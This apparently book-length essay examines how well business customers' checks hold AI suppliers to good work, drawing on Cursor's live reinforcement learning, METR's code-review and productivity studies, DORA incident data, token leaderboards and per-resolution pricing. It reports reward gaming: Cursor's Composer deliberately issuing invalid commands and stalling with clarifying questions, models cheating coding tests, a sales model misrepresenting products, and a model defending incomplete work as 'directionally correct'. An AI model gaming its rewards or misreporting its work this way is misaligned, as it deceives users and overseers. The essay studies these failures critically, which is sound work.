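Anthropic gave way in September, when *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). This is a good example of business customers disciplining a supplier, though they demanded that it see less of their work.

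Both labs still collect metadata from these accounts about how businesses use their products, which OpenAI says helps it "to better understand how our services are used." Tom's Hardware reports that the labs don't train models on this metadata. But they can still use it to decide which tasks to train for, such as spreadsheet work if their customers spend much of the day in spreadsheets.

Some software suppliers are less restrained. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that standard clauses in business software agreements give vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and legal documents. Companies can also buy such records outright. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) discusses Google's proposed purchase, reportedly for $10 million, of Spirit Airlines' business data, including years of internal communications and operational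 records.

With old records like these, unlike with a live customer, the outcomes are already known. Such evidence normally arrives too late to train on. Brown's example is a manufacturer with twenty years of equipment-failure records. Even after the vendor removes every name and serial number, a model can learn which faults turned out to be serious and which repairs worked.

### Training on live coding sessions

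Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with AI built in, has published an unusually detailed account of training on live work. The company started with Tab, its autocomplete model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise.

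Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to ignore a lot fewer. Cursor achieved this improvement using approval alone, since the reward depends only on whether the user pressed a key to accept a suggestion. This works partly because a programmer can often judge a few lines of code at a glance.

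Cursor then applied the idea to Composer, its model for larger tasks, which edits several files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond, and collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions. It converts the responses into rewards and uses them to update the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The speed matters because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to improving the current one.

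In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users wait (latency) fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the first gain is relative and 80% of edits stayed before, about 82% would stay afterwards.

None of the three measures directly shows whether the software worked. Follow-up messages indicate whether the user approves, and latency measures speed. Surviving edits come closest to an outcome check, because a programmer who runs the tests and sees them fail will usually delete or rewrite the code. But code also survives when nobody looks at it closely, and programmers delete good code when their plans change. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a bug that brings down a service the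 following month still counts as a success. Cursor expects the feedback to improve as the model takes on longer jobs, because the user will then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

Composer also found two ways to avoid being marked down. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then averages −0.4, while a discarded example effectively scores 0. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. If this had not been corrected, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

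Both tricks rely on scoring 0, the same option that made Tab better. Tab could score 0 by showing nothing, which Cursor wanted it to do when it was unsure. Composer learned to score 0 in ways Cursor hadn't intended, and the score was the same in both cases. Cursor fixed the first trick by counting broken commands as failures and the second by changing the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, since "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark. The argument has some merit, but their second example gives it only limited support. Cursor says it caught the excess questions through monitoring. Complaints might not have been enough, because a clarifying question seems polite and reasonable to the person who receives it, and the problem shows up only when someone counts how often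 the model asks.

Most of Cursor's business customers are probably outside this loop, so even here the evidence comes disproportionately from individuals. Privacy Mode, which bars training on a user's code, is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. If it is off, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

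### From Cursor to a large laboratory

Cursor was an application company, not a frontier lab, when it trained Composer this way. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A method that works for a coding tool might not appeal to a lab with a billion users and many kinds of work to cover.

That distinction has since blurred. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and pitched it more as a tool for coding and agents than as a consumer chatbot, as Mills reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained it jointly on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data," including developers' interactions with the AI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026).

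This shows that live coding work now reaches a large lab's model, but not that users' reactions served as its reward. Cursor describes the interaction data as material for learning how developers and agents work, and separately describes the reinforcement learning as practice on difficult problems in realistic environments that the companies had built. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports that the model's practice covered coding, office work and specialties such as web development and computer-aided design. Cursor says that Grok 4.7's run was weighted toward problems that take many hours.

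### Building practice versions of paid work

An environment, in this sense, is a practice setting for a model. It consists of the actions the model can take and the files, programs or simulated websites that respond to them. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the result. For example, a coding environment might contain an old version of a program with a known bug. The model tries to fix the bug, and the grader runs tests on the result.

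Software suits this method because much of a programmer's work environment is already on a computer. A developer can copy it exactly, run it many times and reset it after each attempt. Jackson and colleagues say the hard part is simulating the person giving the instructions, and that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." By that reasoning, spreadsheet work should be nearly as easy to simulate as coding, and customer service much harder, because the customer is most of the environment.

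Repetition matters because the usual algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, report that buyers want a minimum success rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128.

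The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. ForkLog, a news site, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. At the going price of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Replicas of software are cheap by comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a copied website costs about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT's agent. Five hundred would cost $10 million. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Computing costs more than either. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training,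 and a projection that OpenAI's research computing would cost $19 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's planned $1 billion for 2025 would then have been about a tenth of its research computing bill that year.

Neither lab's total comes with a breakdown by occupation, but the interviews give a rough order. Mathematics and coding came first. Coding is still a major source of demand, while one interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. The fastest growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, making slides and building spreadsheets. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* describes the same demand for copies of Salesforce and Excel, which had helped Fleet, a two-year-old supplier, reach a valuation of $750 million. In finance, the model must calculate companies'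 growth rates on a replica Bloomberg terminal.

One founder told Barber and Denain that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable." So customer demand leads to practice tasks mainly for work that a grader can score. A grader can easily score an expense report but not advice about whether to close a factory, however much a client would pay for that advice.

Product companies also contribute their own knowledge. Anthropic partners with Benchling on biology, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, although the details are private. A company like Stripe knows how payments go wrong and could use that knowledge to design a practice task without sharing customer records.

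The practice tasks have flaws that a paying customer's work doesn't. Replicas are often buggy, and one lab researcher called buggy ones useless. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up a later version of a program where the bug is already fixed. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and said that graders need many rounds of correction. A grader that only runs tests will accept clumsy code that passes them.

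Developers can add rewards for other qualities, but these make training depend partly on user approval again. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with rewards for coding style and communication as well as correctness. The model loses points for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also loses points for taking too long, with a larger penalty per extra step on easy tasks because users notice the delay there. Nobody rates these simulated sessions, but the rewards include Cursor's best guess at what would annoy a developer.

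### Evaluations, and engineers as their own customers

Labs also choose between finished models, and can use tests that resemble customers' work to do so. This choice shapes the model much less precisely than a reward does, because picking the best of 16 candidates provides at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, while a training run uses millions of scores. But testing finished models can stop a bad version from reaching anyone, which OpenAI's checks failed to do with GPT-4o.

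Cursor built its own evaluation, CursorBench, because it found that scores on public coding tests corresponded only loosely to usefulness. The tasks come from its engineers' actual sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two standard public tests, and the instructions are much shorter. In one example, an engineer complains that an operation reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model has to search through logs full of irrelevant warnings to find that a build tool had introduced the error. CursorBench also measures code quality, efficiency and how the model behaves toward the user. Each new version of Composer from the live loop has to pass CursorBench, which gives Cursor a harder check on a reward that depends heavily on user approval.

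A company can avoid several of the problems with customer data by using its own staff's work. Cursor needs no contract to study its engineers' sessions, and because it runs the service they work on, it can wait months to see whether a change caused trouble. It also chose Composer 2's starting model partly by how well the candidates predicted the company's own code. OpenAI likewise lists information "that our researchers provide or generate" among its training sources in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

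The labs have another reason to treat themselves as customers. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to help build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. If he is right, work by its own researchers would be worth more to Anthropic than almost any contract. Barber and Denain found that labs were building more environments in-house for related reasons, including their expertise in AI research and a wish to keep their training priorities secret.

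One drawback is that AI engineers are not typical customers. A model that suits Cursor's staff will probably suit other programmers, but it's less clear that it will suit an insurance office. The same material can also end up in both the training data and the test. Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed this, left the score out of its comparison, and removed the data for later models.

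### Which route carries more weight

Cursor's choices suggest that the indirect routes matter more for coding. Few companies are better placed to train on live sessions, yet Jackson and colleagues describe simulated environments as the main way developers train models like Composer. Live training makes up for what the simulations fail to capture, mainly the user. If this holds at OpenAI and Anthropic, excluding business data limits their training less than it first appears.

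The problem is worse when a customer's work differs from the practice version. In the invented example from the first section, an outcome check had to catch more than 20% of wrong but agreeable answers for the correct answer to score higher. Suppose that 40% of business requests resemble a practice task, where tests catch 90% of such answers, and that the check catches none in the other 60%. The average catch rate is 36%, above the 20% threshold, but a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart could learn to be accurate in the first and agreeable in the second. Williams and colleagues found that models could learn to treat users differently based on subtler cues. It therefore matters a great deal whether good habits from tested work carry over to untested work, and the data terms can't determine that.

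Much of what businesses buy falls in that second group. When a consultant at Deloitte asks Claude to improve a memo to a client, Anthropic doesn't train on the exchange by default, and nobody has an easy way to test whether the memo was any good. Training evidence for this kind of work has to come from other sources, such as hired raters, AI judges with a list of criteria, and people on personal plans who asked for help with something similar and liked the answer. Deloitte pays business prices, but the model that edits its memos may have learned much of its judgment from consumers' approval.

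## How much business customers' checks catch

Business customers can punish an AI company only for failures they notice, and some checks reveal far more than others. A customer whose programmers read every code change will find problems that never show up in its annual revenue. Software has the best checks, and researchers have studied them most closely.

### Tests and code review

Companies usually judge a coding model's work by whether it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects whether they would accept such work. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real bug reports that grades each fix by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

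To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The "about half" figure adjusts for this strictness, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, METR counts that as 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much bad work the tests catch. Five models each tried 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed. Subtracting 24 points leaves about 32% that the maintainers would accept. So out of every 100 attempts, about 68 weren't good enough, and the tests caught 44 of those, or 65%. Without the allowance for the maintainers' fussiness, the catch rate is 56%. Both estimates assume that the tests never reject a good fix. OpenAI warns that benchmark tests can be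 too strict because they were written for one particular change, but METR's maintainers found only one such case in 27 tasks.

A catch rate of 56–65% is well above the 20% threshold in the invented example from the first section, but it averages over different kinds of flaws. Tests catch nearly all fixes that break the code they run, but they don't detect bad writing in code that works. The maintainers rejected some fixes for breaking other code or not solving the problem, and others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so a buyer looking only at test results would have thought them equally good, although the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

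The share of failures that tests catch can also fall as models improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main change was that fixes that would have failed the tests now passed them but were poorly written. The next model, Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved how well the fixes were written. In the two-task incentive model, pressure to pass tests could either help the unmeasured work or draw effort away from it. Here the unmeasured work improved one model later, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether training on tests affected this.

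The 24-point gap is an outdated estimate for current models. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model METR tested, and Anthropic has released several better ones since. The models also had no chance to revise their work after a rejection, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends against using the benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that the answers had appeared in models' training data.

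Larger jobs leave more room for failures that tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 jobs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, hidden set, which covered only what the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every job. On jobs under 10,000 lines of code, their pass rate on the hidden tests was at most 21 points lower. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning at least one agent passed every visible test on a job but none of the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers ran it.

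Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that a program may fail hidden tests simply because it doesn't work. Deliberate gaming does happen, as with Cursor's Composer, but it appears to be less common than a 43-point gap would suggest. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of 700 answers to programming contest problems found signs of gaming in 60, or 8.6%. Of those 60, 59 failed hidden tests. Contest problems are short, so the rate on long jobs could well be higher.

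A customer can guard against cheating and ordinary mistakes by the model in much the same way, by keeping some tests hidden from it. A bank with its own engineers can do this fairly easily, but a small firm that asks the same assistant to write both the program and its tests has no independent check.

Models seem to be strongest where their work is easy to check. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgment. This fits the idea that verifiable rewards drive progress, but an agent that can easily check its work can also correct its mistakes as it goes, however it was trained.

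### Whether the work got faster

Many companies buy coding assistants mainly to save time, but METR's 2025 trial suggests that asking programmers isn't a very reliable way to find out whether they do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

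The trial used the tools of February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

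METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join admitted to holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Its best guess is that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but the experiment can't reliably measure how much more.

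The developers still seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor at predicting how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

Epoch AI looked at the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, instead of asking developers. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. However, the time estimates come from other AI models, and the analysis measures how much code people added, not whether anyone needed it.

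A developer who turns down paid work rather than give up an assistant must value it. This is stronger evidence than most return visits because the developer loses money. But it doesn't show that the assistant helps, since the developers in the first trial were also convinced and were wrong about the direction of the effect.

Suppliers and buyers still rely heavily on such impressions. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) cites business users' reports of saving 40–60 minutes a day as evidence of measurable impact. Even accurate reports wouldn't show what the employer gained. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees. About 42% said that regular use of AI saved them roughly a working day a week, but half of respondents weren't using the saved time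 for other strategic projects.

Expertise in AI doesn't solve the problem. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026) replied in a May review that the survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### What breaks in production

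It is easier to tell whether a service went down than how much time a tool saved. The main source on this is DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams every year. TechTarget reported that in the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in software delivered and a 7.2% drop in the stability of releases. In 2025, the effect on output was positive, but the effect on stability still was not. ADTmag's *What 2025 DORA Report Means for Developers* (2025) says that teams using AI shipped faster and recovered from failures more quickly but also had more instability, especially where testing and release procedures were weak. DORA changed its measures between the two surveys, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable.

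DORA measures instability mainly in two ways (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code into live use) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, cites figures from DORA's 2026 report on returns to AI. In DORA's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. The report also gives increases of nearly 60% in monthly incidents and 242% in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change).

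Because teams with AI also release more, a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% can mean a much larger rise in the number of failures. If a team used to make 100 changes a month and now makes 133, its failures go from five to eight, a 60% increase. The 242% rise in incidents per pull request is harder to believe alongside the other two figures. If total incidents rose by only 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but the same report links AI to higher output. The 242% probably comes from different teams or a different way of counting incidents, so the 60% is the better figure to use.

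How long a failure takes to appear depends on the bug. A bad release may take a website down within minutes, while a bug in the year-end accounting can go unnoticed until December. Even when failures appear promptly, a team needs time to see that they have become more common. A team that averages five failures a month will have eight or more in about 13% of months by chance, so one bad month proves little. A year with 96 failures instead of the usual 60 would be convincing, but by then the team has probably changed models at least once, and perhaps its staff and procedures too.

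Tracing failures to the AI is even harder. DORA's rates include failures from any cause, and its surveys compare teams that use more AI with teams that use less. The extra failures might come from worse code, or from reviewers who now have a third more changes to read and no extra time. An AI supplier can fix the first problem but can do little about the second. A team could label the changes that AI wrote and compare their failure rate with the rest, but this stops working once AI contributes to nearly every change.

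Developers know there is a problem. Only 25% of those in DORA's 2025 survey trusted AI output a lot or a great deal, according to ADTmag. Low trust helps by making people check more, but a supplier can't tell from general wariness what to correct.

### What the accounts can show

Revenue is one of the measures least affected by flattery. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise use to the financial accounts of several hundred US public companies. It found no meaningful relationship between revenue per employee and either the amount of text ChatGPT generated per employee or the number of messages each active user sent. The relationship was positive for two other measures of use, but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

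In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) took this as a sign that nobody yet knows whether AI helps companies make more money. That may be right, but the study isn't evidence for it, because its revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, as Fortune later clarified. The study tests whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use ChatGPT more heavily, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered anyone's revenue.

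Forlini also asks why OpenAI didn't extend the analysis to revenue after adoption, possibly because the comparison would be very hard to interpret. The median adopter in the study had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for companies that hadn't adopted, and spent far more on research. Such companies might well have outperformed the others without AI. The data also cover an average of only about one and a quarter financial years of use per company. Even the randomized trial in Kenya couldn't establish an average effect on revenue, so a comparison without random assignment is unlikely to establish one.

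Another possible reason is that OpenAI didn't like what it found, and outsiders can't rule that out. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors.

The study found that early-career employees send ChatGPT eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at their company, while managers, directors and executives send fewer than average. The people who sign the contract therefore tend to have less experience of the product than the people they buy it for. More than half of active users do some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and automated tests can't check that writing as they can check code. An executive who wants to know whether the money is well spent has to rely on what employees say or on the usage figures.

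### Rewarding staff for using AI

In early 2026 several large companies settled on usage as their measure of AI. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics," which ranked the company's top 250 AI users by the number of tokens they consumed and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). The total passed 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). That is about 700 million tokens, or more than 500 million words, for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees. Most of it was presumably agents rereading the same files, since no employee could have read even a small part of it.

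At Amazon, employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several suspected managers were watching anyway. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports the same behavior among developers at Microsoft and Salesforce. People in Silicon Valley called it "tokenmaxxing," and some executives encouraged it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

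A business that buys this way behaves much like a consumer app that counts minutes of use. It is worse in one respect, because someone who returns to ChatGPT at least wants something from it, while an engineer running a pointless task doesn't care whether the answer is good. With usage-based pricing, the supplier earns the same amount either way. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that the trend increased revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of their growth in the first half of 2026 therefore didn't show that models were passing anyone's tests, though how much is unknown.

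The fashion didn't last long. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T had also capped their employees' use by June. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that some clients with 20,000 developers were paying perhaps $200 a month for each, or $4 million a month in total, and that token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In October, Amazon issued engineering guidelines warning that using more tokens doesn't mean delivering more value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*).

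To their credit, large companies corrected an expensive mistake within about half a year, but it was the bill that alerted them. A bill arrives every month, covers all use, and can't be lowered by a persuasive chatbot, but it doesn't show what the company got for its money. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. From the bill alone, a company can't tell whether a cap of $1,500 a month would be a costly error, as it would be if Bosworth was right about that engineer, or a bargain, as it would be if he was as wrong as the developers in METR's first trial.

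Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, would instead rank engineers by what they produce. That is better, but AI also makes it very easy to produce more code than anyone needs.

OpenAI still ranks its customers by volume. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) defines "frontier firms" as the top 10% by AI usage each month. They generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. OpenAI says the measure is a proxy for depth of use. Amazon's employees were inflating the same measure, which OpenAI applies to whole companies.

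### Paying per resolved case

A company that pays for each result doesn't have to pay for pointless use. This pricing has gone furthest in customer service. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolved case, and it counts a case as resolved whether the customer confirms that the answer helped or just stops replying.

How good a deal this is depends on how many of the customers who go quiet had given up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has 1,000 conversations a month. In 300 the customer confirms, in 300 the customer goes quiet, and in 400 the agent passes the case to a person. The bill is $594. If a third of the quiet customers had given up, the shop got 500 real resolutions at $1.19 each. If two thirds had given up, it got 400 at about $1.49. The invoice is the same in both cases, but the shop could estimate the share who had given up by phoning some of the quiet customers. If 50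 answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points. The calls would take an afternoon or two, though a shop might not think to make them.

The definition also affects when an agent should admit that it doesn't know. The supplier earns nothing if the agent passes the case to a person, but earns $0.99 if the agent makes a plausible guess and the customer doesn't come back. If the customer does come back, the supplier loses the charge and earns nothing, the same as if the agent had passed the case on. Guessing therefore never loses money, leaving aside computing costs and reputation. Cursor's autocomplete model, by contrast, lost points for a bad suggestion.

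A customer could write the same idea into a contract, but the penalty would work only if the customer was good at finding mistakes. Suppose the supplier had to pay the shop $2 for every wrong answer the shop found, and the shop found half of them. A wrong answer would then cost the supplier about $0.51 on average, and guessing would be profitable only when the answer was at least 34% likely to be right. If the shop found only a fifth of the wrong answers, each one would still earn the supplier about $0.39 on average, and guessing would always be profitable.

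Shops may not try very hard to find customers who give up, because each one saves the shop the cost of a human agent. The loss falls first on the customer, who is not a party to the shop's contract for the assistant. The shop loses money later, if that customer buys elsewhere.

### Sales won by misleading the buyer

Sales are a more objective signal than silence, because a customer either pays or doesn't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn from sales. They had two small open models write competing sales pitches for electronic goods. Another AI model played 20 shoppers who chose between the pitches, and training pushed each model toward the pitches that most of the shoppers preferred.

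One of the two, a Llama model, got better at selling, with its new pitches beating its old ones about 56% of the time. El and Zou got the same result when they showed pairs of pitches to real people. But the model also misrepresented products slightly more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

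The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the effect look bigger and neater than it was. The 6.3% means that the model's win rate in these contests was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and it comes from a different training method than the 14%. The method with the best sales result raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, a difference that chance could easily produce.

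The other model, Qwen, fits the paper's title even less well, because under one method its misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches while its success with shoppers barely changed. Misrepresentation rose in all four combinations of model and method, so El and Zou are probably right about the direction, but their experiment is weak evidence for a large effect.

The mechanism is still plausible. The simulated shoppers chose before any product arrived, so they couldn't punish a false claim. Delaying the rating solved much the same problem in the earlier experiment with shopping advice. A retailer could get part of the same benefit by counting a sale only after the return period ends. This would catch the silicone case if the buyer minded enough to return the product, but not a false claim about something buyers can't easily check, such as battery life in the third year.

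From the retailer's point of view, nothing went wrong. The measure was quick and objective, and the retailer could tell which pitch had made each sale. But the measure recorded only the seller's outcome, and the buyer was the one misled. US law forbids deceptive sales practices, so the retailer may eventually pay for the false claims, but a lawsuit would come far too late to help in training.

### Ranking the checks

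The table ranks these checks by how well they let a customer hold an AI supplier to good work. The ranking uses the five properties from the first section, and the grades on each are judgments. Independence means that neither a persuasive answer nor anyone with a motive can easily change the result. "Good" means good for the customer, so a check that is good on cost is cheap, and one that is good on delay is quick.

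| Rank | Check | Independence | Delay | Coverage | Traceability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests the model never sees | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| 2 | Review by an expert | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| 3 | Tests the model can see | Fair | Good | Fair on small jobs, poor on large ones | Good | Good |
| 4 | Production incidents | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
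| 5 | Resolved cases | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| 6 | Sales | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| 7 | Staff's estimates of time saved | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| 8 | Revenue per employee | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| 9 | Volume of AI use | Poor | Good | None | Good | Good |

This order differs from the one that adding up the grades would give, because one bad grade can make a check useless. Volume of use is quick, cheap and easy to trace, but it ranks last because it doesn't detect failures. Revenue is hard to fake, but a company can't trace it back to anything a model did. Production incidents could reasonably rank higher for a business such as an airline or a hospital, where one serious failure matters more than many pieces of clumsy code.

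The two best checks need skilled people, either to write the tests or to read the code. Most of the large customers that Anthropic depends on can presumably afford these checks, but they don't necessarily use them. Amazon and Meta employ some of the best software engineers in the world, yet in the spring of 2026 their staff were competing over who could use the most tokens.

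## Whether market discipline extends to failures customers cannot see

A bank that checks an assistant's code with hidden tests can hold the supplier to good code. It cannot do the same for the client memos and hiring advice that the assistant writes for other staff, because nobody tests those. This may not matter much if good habits carry over from tested to untested work, and consumers would then benefit from standards that businesses had paid for, but bad habits could carry over too.

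Market discipline could extend to failures customers cannot see because AI companies sell closely related models to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and organizations doing research in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore separates customers by what they might do with the model, so banks and teenagers can end up using the same one. ChatGPT comes closer to offering a separate product for each taste, since users can choose its personality.

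### Cheating that spreads from coding

The most worrying evidence that misbehavior carries over from one kind of work to another comes from coding, which has the best checks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned reward hacking in coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists deception, sabotage of research and autonomous cyberattacks among the kinds of misconduct that research has linked to reward hacking. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) mentions a related result, in which training on insecure code or bad advice caused misbehavior well outside those subjects.

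One possible explanation is that training reinforces both a particular trick and the general tendency that produced it. For example, rewarding a model with full marks for editing the file that contains its tests could make it more likely to do so again, and also more ready to ignore what users obviously want in other tasks.

In February 2026, Anthropic called this kind of spread "the main avenue" by which it could foresee a model developing dangerous goals in the near future. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training, so fixing the reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough. METR also found some mild misconduct by the model, Claude Opus 4.6, that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, the model often defended an incomplete solution as "directionally correct," and a busy customer might well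 accept that defense.

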